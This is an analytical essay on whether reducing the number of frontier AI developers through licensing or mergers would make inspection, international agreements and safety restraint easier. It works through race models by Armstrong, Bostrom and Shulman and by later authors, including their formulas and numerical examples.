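# Would fewer frontier AI developers make oversight, verification and restraint easier?

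## The argument for having fewer developers

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Licensing them would bar anyone from training or releasing a model above some threshold without a government's permission. The threshold is often an amount of computation used in training, known as a compute threshold, and the rule can apply to a model or its developer. Regulators can use this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

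The idea has had support from the companies it would cover. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asking the US Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his plan, models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The same month, the US government began deciding case by case which frontier models the public could use, an arrangement that the Center for American Progress' *The Trump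 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes as voluntary in name only.

Critics say licensing would mostly protect the companies already in front. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the consultant Eric Miller called safety rules built to Anthropic's scale "barriers to entry". Defenders of a small field reply that it also has safety benefits. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," the economist Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the news service of the University of Chicago's public policy school. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they can afford safety as well as speed.

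### The entrenchment objection

One version of the objection is that testing and paperwork burden a small company more than a large one. Miller's example, a start-up of ten people that cannot staff a complicated compliance regime, is a poor one against a compute threshold. Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, and ten people without that money would normally stay far below the threshold. Licensing would constrain a well-funded challenger that is about to cross it. Howard (2023) is concerned with that kind of company in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, because it would need permission before it could build anything as good as what the incumbents already have.

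The threshold is also hard to keep in the right place. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a capability that takes huge computing power today will take far less in 6, 12 or 18 months. A government that left its threshold unchanged would start to miss dangerous models, but if it lowered the threshold to keep up, it would cover smaller and smaller companies, and Miller's start-up would seem less far-fetched.

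The other version is about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. Howard sees a similar path for AI, since a licensing board would have the final say over who may build the most powerful technology there is. Capture is the more serious worry for anyone who wants few developers for safety reasons, because a captured agency would inspect the incumbents badly, while a regulator could still inspect them well if newcomers faced high costs.

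Konwinski, a computer scientist who wants a publicly supported research commons, goes further and denies that concentration is safer at all. His argument is that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If only the staff of a few secretive companies can study frontier models, fewer people will find the faults. (Aviation is Amodei's model too, but for its regulator.)

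Licensing could entrench Anthropic and OpenAI and still make a catastrophe less likely, so the points above don't settle whether having fewer developers would bring the benefits its defenders expect.

### Inspection, agreement and restraint

The safety reply bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The inspection claim is that a government can watch a few developers more closely than many. Each company has its own training runs, security arrangements and internal uses of AI, and an inspector has to learn them all. People who can do that are scarce. Ball expects auditors to need extreme technical expertise and salaries well above government scales. An agency that could keep a team inside each of three companies would have to spread the same people thinly across thirty. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* opposes licensing but acknowledges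 the appeal of letting a government see what licensed developers build and how they deploy it. It objects that a licence requirement is not enough to stop malicious developers. That points to a general weakness in the inspection claim, which is that inspectors can watch only the developers they know about.

The agreement claim is that a treaty should be easier to reach and to police if fewer countries have frontier developers. Each additional country has its own interests to satisfy, can refuse to sign, and adds sites that need verification, meaning checks by inspection, records or technical devices that a party does what it agreed to do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification should be much easier if an agreement covers only the most capable systems. One reason is that a treaty would have something tangible to govern. A trained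 model is a file, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that making one at the frontier takes hugely expensive equipment and energy.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks there are already few enough leaders involved that people should stop calling coordination hopeless. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace 2026) names four company leaders who have warned of grave danger from AI (Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk) and adds the leader of China. Grace asks what would stop these people if they decided they wanted a mutual pause. This is a fair challenge to fatalism, but Grace supposes they could work out the hard part, verification and policing, and doesn't describe how.

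One argument for having fewer developers is that each would have fewer rivals and so feel less pressure to cut safety work, which would make restraint easier. Restraint here means developing or releasing models more slowly, or with more safety work, than developers would if they considered only competition. A company that delays a model for extra tests risks losing customers, investors and staff to a rival that does not, and the more rivals it has, the more likely at least one of them is to go ahead.

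Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend six more months on tests or release at once. If both test, each scores 3. If both release, each scores 2. If only one releases, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company scores one point more by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by testing. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July, when some OpenAI staff were calling for a coordinated slowdown.

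That trap needs only two players, so shrinking a field from ten companies to two does not remove it. For consolidation to make restraint easier, either the temptation to cut safety must weaken as rivals disappear, or the remaining companies must find it easier to strike a bargain and keep it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the first possibility with a mathematical model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Even so, the economists find that consolidation improves welfare only in some environments.

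### Fewer companies, fewer countries or one project

"Fewer developers" can mean fewer companies in one country, fewer countries with a frontier developer, or a single project, where one organisation does all the frontier development for a country or a bloc of allies. People in this debate switch between these meanings, which matters because each safety claim depends on a different count. A national inspector's workload depends on the number of companies in the country. The difficulty of a treaty depends mainly on the number of governments that must sign. Pressure to cut back on safety can come from any rival close enough to catch up, wherever it is based.

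If an American licensing rule were so strict that only Anthropic passed, the United States would go from several frontier developers to one. China would still have its own, since Moonshot AI in Beijing needs no American licence to train a model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best public models on a common scale on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before.

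American inspectors would then have only one company to visit, though treaty negotiators would still face the same two governments. Anthropic would have no American rivals, but it would still have a Chinese one roughly three months behind. That would give it more time to slow down than it has now, but hardly enough for a long delay. The gap could also be wider or narrower than it looks because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so inspectors would have to consider other people as well as the developers.

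The number of countries with frontier developers can also fall without ending the race between companies. If every Chinese developer stopped tomorrow, a treaty would no longer have to include China, its most difficult signatory, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing one another.

A single project removes rivalry only within the country or bloc that sets it up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists reduced racing between Western projects as one effect of a merger, but finds the effect on racing with China unclear. The United States might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up in response.

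### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Three American companies lead frontier AI development: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind. Users ranked the models differently in anonymous votes on the website Arena. Google held the top three places in the week to 22 November, Meta was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes record which answers people prefer, so they are a weaker guide to dangerous capability than a test of difficult work.

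Which companies behind the leaders count as "near" the frontier depends on the measure. Moonshot has the strongest claim among Chinese developers, and Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, have good claims in the United States. Amazon is a little further back, and Raschka puts its Ergo model 177 days behind. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China also build large general-purpose models, as do Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States. A reasonable count is three leaders, all in one country, and three or four close followers across two countries.

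The number of frontier developers changes quickly. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found six companies with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third overall. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index that gives most of its weight to private or held-out questions. This change widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12, though Moonshot's model had not become worse.

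The summer's jump from two companies to six also matters for the licensing dispute. Konwinski is right that the cost of training pushes the field towards concentration, but several companies caught up with the July frontier within weeks, so cost alone was not keeping the number down to two or three. A strict licensing rule might have kept it that low, so licensing could limit the number of developers more than cost does.

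### The AI Impacts case for mergers

The claim that having fewer developers would make restraint easier is older than the quarrel over Amodei's plan. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short post from about 2023, argues that several leading companies may become less cautious as each tries to get ahead. The incentives may not amount to a race, but companies that believe they are in one may speed up anyway, and they would be less likely to believe it if they had fewer competitors. A single company with a clear lead could move carefully if it cared about safety. AI Impacts therefore favours horizontal integration, in which companies doing the same kind of work merge or cooperate.

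The post opposes vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production. It imagines an industry with one maker of AI chips, one supplier of operating systems, one collector of training data, one company that trains base models and one that fine-tunes them for use. Any of the five could make further progress harder if it became alarmed, because the others depend on it and have no competitor to turn to, though probably none could stop progress completely. If a single company owned the whole chain, restraint would depend entirely on that company's caution.

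Suppose, to use an invented number, that each company independently has a 30 per cent chance of being cautious enough to slow down. The chance that five rivals doing the same work all slow down is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, and merging them raises it to 30 per cent. With five monopolists along a supply chain, the chance that at least one slows down is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, and merging them lowers it to 30 per cent.

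The last figure is too generous. Companies that profit from the same boom are unlikely to decide independently, and a chip-maker without competitors still loses sales when it slows its customers down. The real industry is also very different from the imagined one. Howard observed in 2023 that Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and writes its own software, so it has few powerful suppliers that could hold it back. A merger between Google and another frontier developer would remove a rival, as AI Impacts wants, but it would also enlarge the kind of vertically integrated company that AI Impacts warns against.

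AI Impacts notes that competition law usually tolerates vertical mergers and treats horizontal ones, which combine direct rivals, as the problem. That makes sense when faster progress and lower prices are good. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, the post takes the opposite view, favoring horizontal mergers over vertical ones. It doesn't estimate how far competitive pressure would fall if five rivals became four, or two. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already tried to calculate that in 2013 with a race model, a mathematical game in which rivals compete to finish first and can gain speed by giving up safety.

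## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out their model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They assume that the first team to build a true AI will gain enormously, but that a careless winner may cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. They then calculate how much safety each team gives up, and how that amount changes as the number of teams grows.

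### How the race works

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, which stands for the talent, money and other resources that determine how fast a team could build AI if it took no precautions. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.

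After that, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

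Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses safety of 0.7, while another has a capability of 0.6 and chooses safety of 0.3. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The weaker team could win because it was only 0.2 behind in capability, and a team can gain up to one point by cutting safety. Cutting safety can therefore make up for almost any capability gap when μ is small, but it often can't when μ is 4, because the gaps between teams then tend to be larger than one point.

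Every team wants the highest expected payoff, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it step by step, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. They solve the game for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

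Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI organisations largely did not know their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

Since every team is equally ignorant, all of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning pays s on average and losing to an equally safe rival pays (1 − e)s, so a win is worth es more than a loss, and the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/μ. The cut also has a cost. In the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

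es/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

Safety can't go above 1, so if the formula gives a larger number, the teams are completely safe. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

More teams lead to less safety, as an example with e = 1 and μ = 1 shows. Suppose every team starts at a safety level of 0.5, so a win is worth 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, a gain of 0.005. The cut also makes a win worth 0.01 less, but this matters only if the team wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the expected loss is also 0.005 and no team has a reason to cut further. With five teams, the gain is the same but the expected loss is only 0.002, so every team keeps cutting until safety falls to 0.2.

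So a given cut in safety helps a team just as much in a small field as in a large one. But in a large field the team will probably lose, so it has little reason to care how safe its own AI would have been. This mechanism differs from the one in the AI Impacts post, where companies speed up because they believe they are in a race.

Safety never falls to zero in this case unless μ does, because each cut in safety makes winning less valuable. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book about advanced AI, also argues that a team that spends nothing on safety is competing for a worthless outcome, and would often prefer a smaller chance of a better one.

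With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. Going from ten teams to nine lowers the risk by about one percentage point, while going from three to two lowers it by 17. Going from ten to five lowers it by 10 points, a third of the drop from five to two. If a licensing rule cut today's field from about seven frontier developers to the three leaders, the risk with these settings would fall from 86 to 67 per cent, and removing one more would lower it by nearly as much again, to 50 per cent.

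The percentages mean very little, because nobody has measured e or μ for the AI industry and setting both to 1 mainly keeps the arithmetic simple. The shape of the curve is more useful for judging the argument that licensing reduces racing. Based on that shape, licensing should bring a modest benefit if it reduces a large field of developers to a smaller one, and a large benefit only if it leaves two or three.

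None of these formulas applies to a single team, which wins whatever it does and gains nothing by cutting safety. It would choose complete safety, so the risk would be zero. The equation for s would wrongly give a safety level of 0.5 with n = 1, e = 1 and μ = 0.5. When e and μ are both 1, going from two teams to one therefore reduces the risk more than removing one team from any larger group, from 50 per cent to zero. The zero follows directly from the assumptions that complete safety is possible and that the team knows how to achieve it.

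### The exception to the rule about numbers

Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which a bigger field can be safer. It arises when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team then knows it will probably win, so it has more to lose by being careless. A weak team knows it can hardly win at all unless it takes risks. In equilibrium a team with capability c chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1)

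until c reaches en − e + 1, and complete safety from there up. That expression is the capability at which a team stops taking risks. Call it the cut-off. It rises with the number of teams, because a team needs to be stronger to feel secure against more rivals.

Whoever has the highest capability wins, so the risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s over the possible capabilities of the best team:

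- If μ is below the cut-off, the risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].
- If μ is at or above the cut-off, the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ].

With e = 0.5, the cut-off is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. At μ = 2, the risk is 18.75 per cent with two teams and 44.4 per cent with five, so the smaller field is much safer. At μ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, so the larger field is slightly safer.

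Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and that a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner. That is right, but a larger field also raises the cut-off below which teams take risks. At μ = 4, the cut-off is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The chance that every team falls below it is 14 per cent with two teams and 24 per cent with five, so the larger field has a risk-taking winner more often. It is still safer overall, because when the best of five teams falls below the cut-off, it is usually only a little below and takes only small risks. When the winner does take risks, the chance of disaster averages one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

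These two effects balance only briefly as the number of teams grows. At the same values, e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is about 3.1 per cent for both three and four teams, then rises to 4.0 per cent for five, 6.4 per cent for six and 34 per cent for ten. So even in this case the risk is lowest with a small number of teams, though not the smallest possible number.

The exception also applies only to races that are already fairly safe. At e = 0.5, three teams become safer than two only once μ passes about 2.7, when the risk is down to roughly 10 per cent. At e = 1, this happens at a μ of about 5, where the risk is around 5 per cent. The result therefore can't support an argument for more developers if the AI race is very dangerous, and if the race is mostly a contest of skill, adding developers would reduce the risk by only a percentage point or two.

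### When everyone knows the ranking

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the best team and its nearest rival matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this gap Δ (delta).

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. To make up the gap of Δ, the runner-up has to be less safe than the leader by at least that amount. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up gets at most s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by accepting defeat. It accepts defeat as long as s − Δ is at most (1 − e)s, which means s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

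With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. With e = 0.5 and the same gap, the risk is 40 per cent. Averaging over all the gaps that chance might produce gives the overall risk:

- If μ is below e, the risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)].
- If μ is at or above e, the risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

Adding teams always increases the average risk here, because a larger field is more likely to have two teams close together at the top. But that average is over randomly drawn fields, and a licensing rule wouldn't remove developers at random. Suppose four teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and e = 1. The gap at the top is 0.3, so the risk is 70 per cent. If a regulator excludes the two weakest teams, neither the gap nor the risk changes. If the leader buys the runner-up and keeps its own capability of 0.9, the gap grows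 to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. If the runner-up and the third team merge and reach 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent.

This is a serious problem for using the model to defend licensing. Licensing would mostly stop challengers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be just as close to one another afterwards. It would help only if one of the excluded companies would otherwise have reached the top. That is plausible, since several companies caught up quickly in the summer of 2026, but the benefit is narrower than the formulas imply.

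### Why more information can be dangerous

The paper's most surprising result concerns what the teams know. The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 0.5, calculated from the formulas above.

| μ | Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
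| 2 | 5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Two teams that know nothing take no risks, even at μ = 1, where they would face a risk above 40 per cent if they knew everything. A team that doesn't know it is weak, or that its rival is close, has no special reason to take risks to get ahead.

Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' capabilities makes the race safer at μ = 1 and more dangerous at μ = 4. When capabilities are private, a dangerous outcome can occur only if every team is weak, since a single strong team would win safely. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. When capabilities are public, a dangerous outcome requires only a runner-up close behind the leader, and the chance of that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. The exception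 from the last part also disappears. At μ = 4, five teams that know everyone's capability face more than twice the risk that two do.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on the best score always winning. They generalised the two-country model by adding luck, so the country with the lower score sometimes wins. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when luck played a small part. Ignorance was still never worse than private knowledge.

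Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and it learned that the Soviet Union had four. The United States had taken the risks of a weak team because it wrongly believed it was losing, and accurate information might have led it to take fewer. In the case of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, accurate information intensified the competition. Its launch in 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviet Union was further along than they had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to run slowly.

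Inspection reveals what developers can do, but it need not cause the harm in the model, which comes from what rivals learn. A government inspector who measures Anthropic's newest model and tells only the government does not change what OpenAI knows. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom (2017) judged that openness about capabilities allows better oversight and planning, but in some models could make racing worse. He noted that some developers might aim their disclosures at particular audiences.

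Confidentiality is harder to arrange under a treaty. If American and Chinese officials check each other's developers, they may learn how close the race is, and each government has a strong incentive to tell its own companies. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also get in the way of building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain in a model where firms can respond to each other over time.

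As of December 2026, much of this information is already public. Anyone can look up how the released models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare. The companies can still hide how good their unreleased models are, so that is the only part of the information problem that inspection could make much worse.

### Merging teams or making them less hostile

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. They saw little use for splitting teams up, even when having more teams is safer, because the separated teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

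Armstrong and colleagues also favoured lowering enmity. In the no-information case, the equation s = μ/(en) contains e and n only as a product, so halving the enmity among ten teams reduces the risk as much as removing five of them. At μ = 1, either step takes the risk from 90 to 80 per cent. Their suggested methods include building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A joint project can reduce the number of teams and also lower enmity by giving former rivals a stake in the same success. Bostrom later also suggested cross-holdings of stock, in which competing developers own parts of one another.

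*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines the effect of a windfall clause, under which every developer commits in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. A company then loses less if a rival wins the race, because part of the rival's profit goes to causes the company also values. If τ is the share pledged and d is how bad a donation seems to a developer, on the same scale as enmity, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

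Suppose five teams with e = 1 pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, with d = 0.2. Their effective enmity falls to 0.56. With no information and μ = 1, the risk drops from 80 to 64 per cent, slightly below the 67 per cent they would face if they merged into three teams. All five teams would still exist, which would suit people who worry about concentrated power.

Bova and colleagues found that developers would gain from joining such a clause in a wide range of conditions, and most of all when the race was most dangerous. The clause's weak point is that the winner might not pay, since a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to resist any court that tried to make it. A merger has the advantage of not depending on such a promise, but it is much harder to undo.

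### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues knew their model was simple and mentioned several possible refinements, including enmity that varies between teams and uncertain information about capabilities. Some of the simplifications hardly affect the model's conclusion about the number of teams, but others can reverse it.

In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real companies release AI systems alongside one another, and any of those systems might do serious harm. If each developer independently had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, two developers would both avoid it 81 per cent of the time, and five would all avoid it only 59 per cent of the time, even if competition never made anyone less careful. The model may understate the case for fewer developers in this respect. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that teams invest less in safety when the loser's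 precautions affect the outcome, because each team then gets less of the benefit of its own care.

Every team in the model dislikes every other team equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. Differences in enmity matter for licensing within one country. Suppose everyone knows that the leading American company has a capability of 0.9, a second American company has 0.8 and a foreign company has 0.6. The second American company has an enmity of 0.2 towards the leader, and the foreign company has an enmity of 1. Under the rule that safety can't exceed the capability gap divided by enmity, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.5 if its only rival were the second American company. The foreign company is further behind, but its greater enmity lowers that limit to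 0.3. Closing the second American company would therefore make no difference to the leader's safety level.

In the model, safety always slows a team down, and each unit of safety takes a full unit off its score. Some real precautions probably help a company compete. A company whose models leak customers' data will lose customers, so no race will lead it to give up protecting that data. It is the slow precautions, such as months of extra testing, that are dangerous to leave to competition. If better methods halved the speed lost to a given level of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. In the no-information case, that would double each team's safety, up to the maximum of 1, and so help as much as halving the number of teams. Reducing the speed lost to safety may not always help this much. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a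 scenario that a related model can produce, in which every company learns how to make its AI safer but the systems they deploy are just as risky as before.

The model has no regulator. This omission matters most for a debate about licensing, because a licence normally comes with safety rules. Suppose a regulator could make every team keep its safety at 0.8 or above. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no information, every team would choose exactly 0.8, since each would like to go lower. The risk would be 20 per cent whether there were two teams or ten. Ten regulated teams would be far safer than two unregulated ones, which face a risk of 50 per cent.

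With an effective minimum standard, the number of developers no longer affects restraint. It still affects inspection, because the regulator has to check that each team meets the standard, so someone who trusts the regulator should care about the number of developers mainly because of the inspectors' workload. Anyone without that trust has to rely on the weaker incentives that come from having fewer rivals. A minimum standard must also cover the right thing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because companies would gain as much as before from speeding up.

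The model fixes the number of teams, so none can enter or leave the race, but a safer race is more attractive to join. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no information, each of two teams wins half the time and then succeeds half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If a third team enters, each team's payoff falls to 0.11. The newcomer still gains, because it would get nothing by staying out, but the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Unless entry is expensive or a licensing rule prevents it, mergers could make room for new companies.

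The model also leaves out what happens to the resources of a team that disappears. It treats a removal as one fewer random draw, and the surviving teams are no stronger than before. In the newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry's total resources stay the same, so each remaining firm has more. A real merger would probably fall between the two, because some researchers would stay and others would leave to start a competitor.

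Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down after a frightening test result, match a rival's restraint, or punish a rival that breaks a promise. Bostrom's paper on openness gives an example where timing could matter, in which a finished AI system needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a long lead could do that work, while one in a close race might have to give up first place to do it. Bostrom also thought that a larger pool of competitors would find it harder to coordinate.

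That argument is about bargaining, and the 2013 model can't test it. Armstrong and colleagues raise the possibility that teams in an especially dangerous race could agree to be safer than they would be at the Nash equilibrium, but they don't work out whether two teams would keep such an agreement more reliably than ten.

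## Later models of races, mistakes and agreements

### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. Developers can therefore copy a successful rival or retaliate against a careless one, which the teams in the 2013 model could not do.

In each round, N developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays c for its precautions, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. If k developers are safe, one round pays:

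- each safe developer: b/(k + s(N − k)) − c
- each unsafe developer: s × b/(k + s(N − k))

The term k + s(N − k) is the developers' combined speed. These payoffs assume that unsafe developers never get caught. In the full model they sometimes do, and then they earn nothing in that round. Whoever finishes the race first also wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

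Suppose b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If everyone is safe, each developer earns 1.0 per round when there are two developers and loses 0.2 when there are five. The temptation to cheat hardly changes, because a developer that switches to unsafe gains 1.40 with two developers and 1.29 with five. Most of that gain is the saved cost of precautions, which doesn't depend on the number of developers. But each developer's share of the market falls from 2 to 0.8, which is too little to cover that cost. With more than four developers, all of them would lose money every round if everyone were safe.

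Dziuda made a similar argument for a smaller number of companies that can afford safety. The argument depends on newcomers not enlarging the market and on every developer paying the full cost of safety itself. If five companies could share a single cost for safety research, each would earn 0.6 per round by being safe.

The prize for finishing first makes numbers matter more. When the finish is close, the prize is worth far more than the market income along the way. Developers as a group then do better by being safe only if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent at s = 1.5. This threshold is the same for any number of developers, but it doesn't determine how they will behave. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever earns most. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, while an unsafe one always gets a share and splits it only with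 other unsafe developers. Safe behaviour therefore spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only if

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

At s = 1.5, that threshold is 78 per cent for two developers, 88 for three, 94 for five and 98 for ten.

Regulation helps in the gap between the two thresholds, where everyone would gain from safety but competition leads them away from it. The gap runs from 33 to 78 per cent with two developers and from 33 to 94 per cent with five. Above the gap, developers act safely without regulation. Below it, a safety rule makes them worse off, because they would all prefer to take the risk and finish sooner. Han and colleagues also find that regulation can do harm when the finish is a long way off. Safe behaviour is then common, and if the risk of disaster is fairly low, developers may already be more cautious than is good for their average earnings,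 and closer monitoring would make them more so.

The warning about harmful regulation carries little weight for catastrophic risks. The model measures welfare by the developers' average earnings per round, so finishing 1.5 times as fast counts as much as winning a prize 1.5 times as large. That is why a disaster risk of up to one in three can look acceptable. In the basic version, only the unsafe developers lose their winnings in a disaster. In another, their rivals lose too, but neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race.

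The basic model also lets every developer race against every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers in networks where each races only against its neighbours. Arranging them in a regular grid changed almost nothing, but unsafe behaviour fell sharply in networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few. They suggest that a regulator could influence the whole population by targeting a well-chosen minority, which would give a large field one advantage of a small one. However, the simulated networks had at least 100 members, so the result fits the wider AI industry better than a frontier of about seven companies.

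### Pledging the prize

Developers in a larger field can also gain more from an agreement. Bova and colleagues worked this out by adding the windfall clause, which shares out the winner's profits, to the 2013 model. If all developers pledge the whole prize to good causes, none has a reason to race, so all choose complete safety. Each then gets a payoff of 1 − d, where d is how bad the donation seems to it on a scale where a disaster is 1. A developer should sign if 1 − d exceeds its expected payoff from racing.

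With an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and public knowledge of capabilities during the race, that expected payoff is 0.58 for each of two developers and 0.33 for each of five. Two developers would therefore sign if d is at most 0.42, and five would sign if it is at most 0.67. A race among five is so dangerous that each would accept the clause even if it preferred a rival's win to the money being donated.

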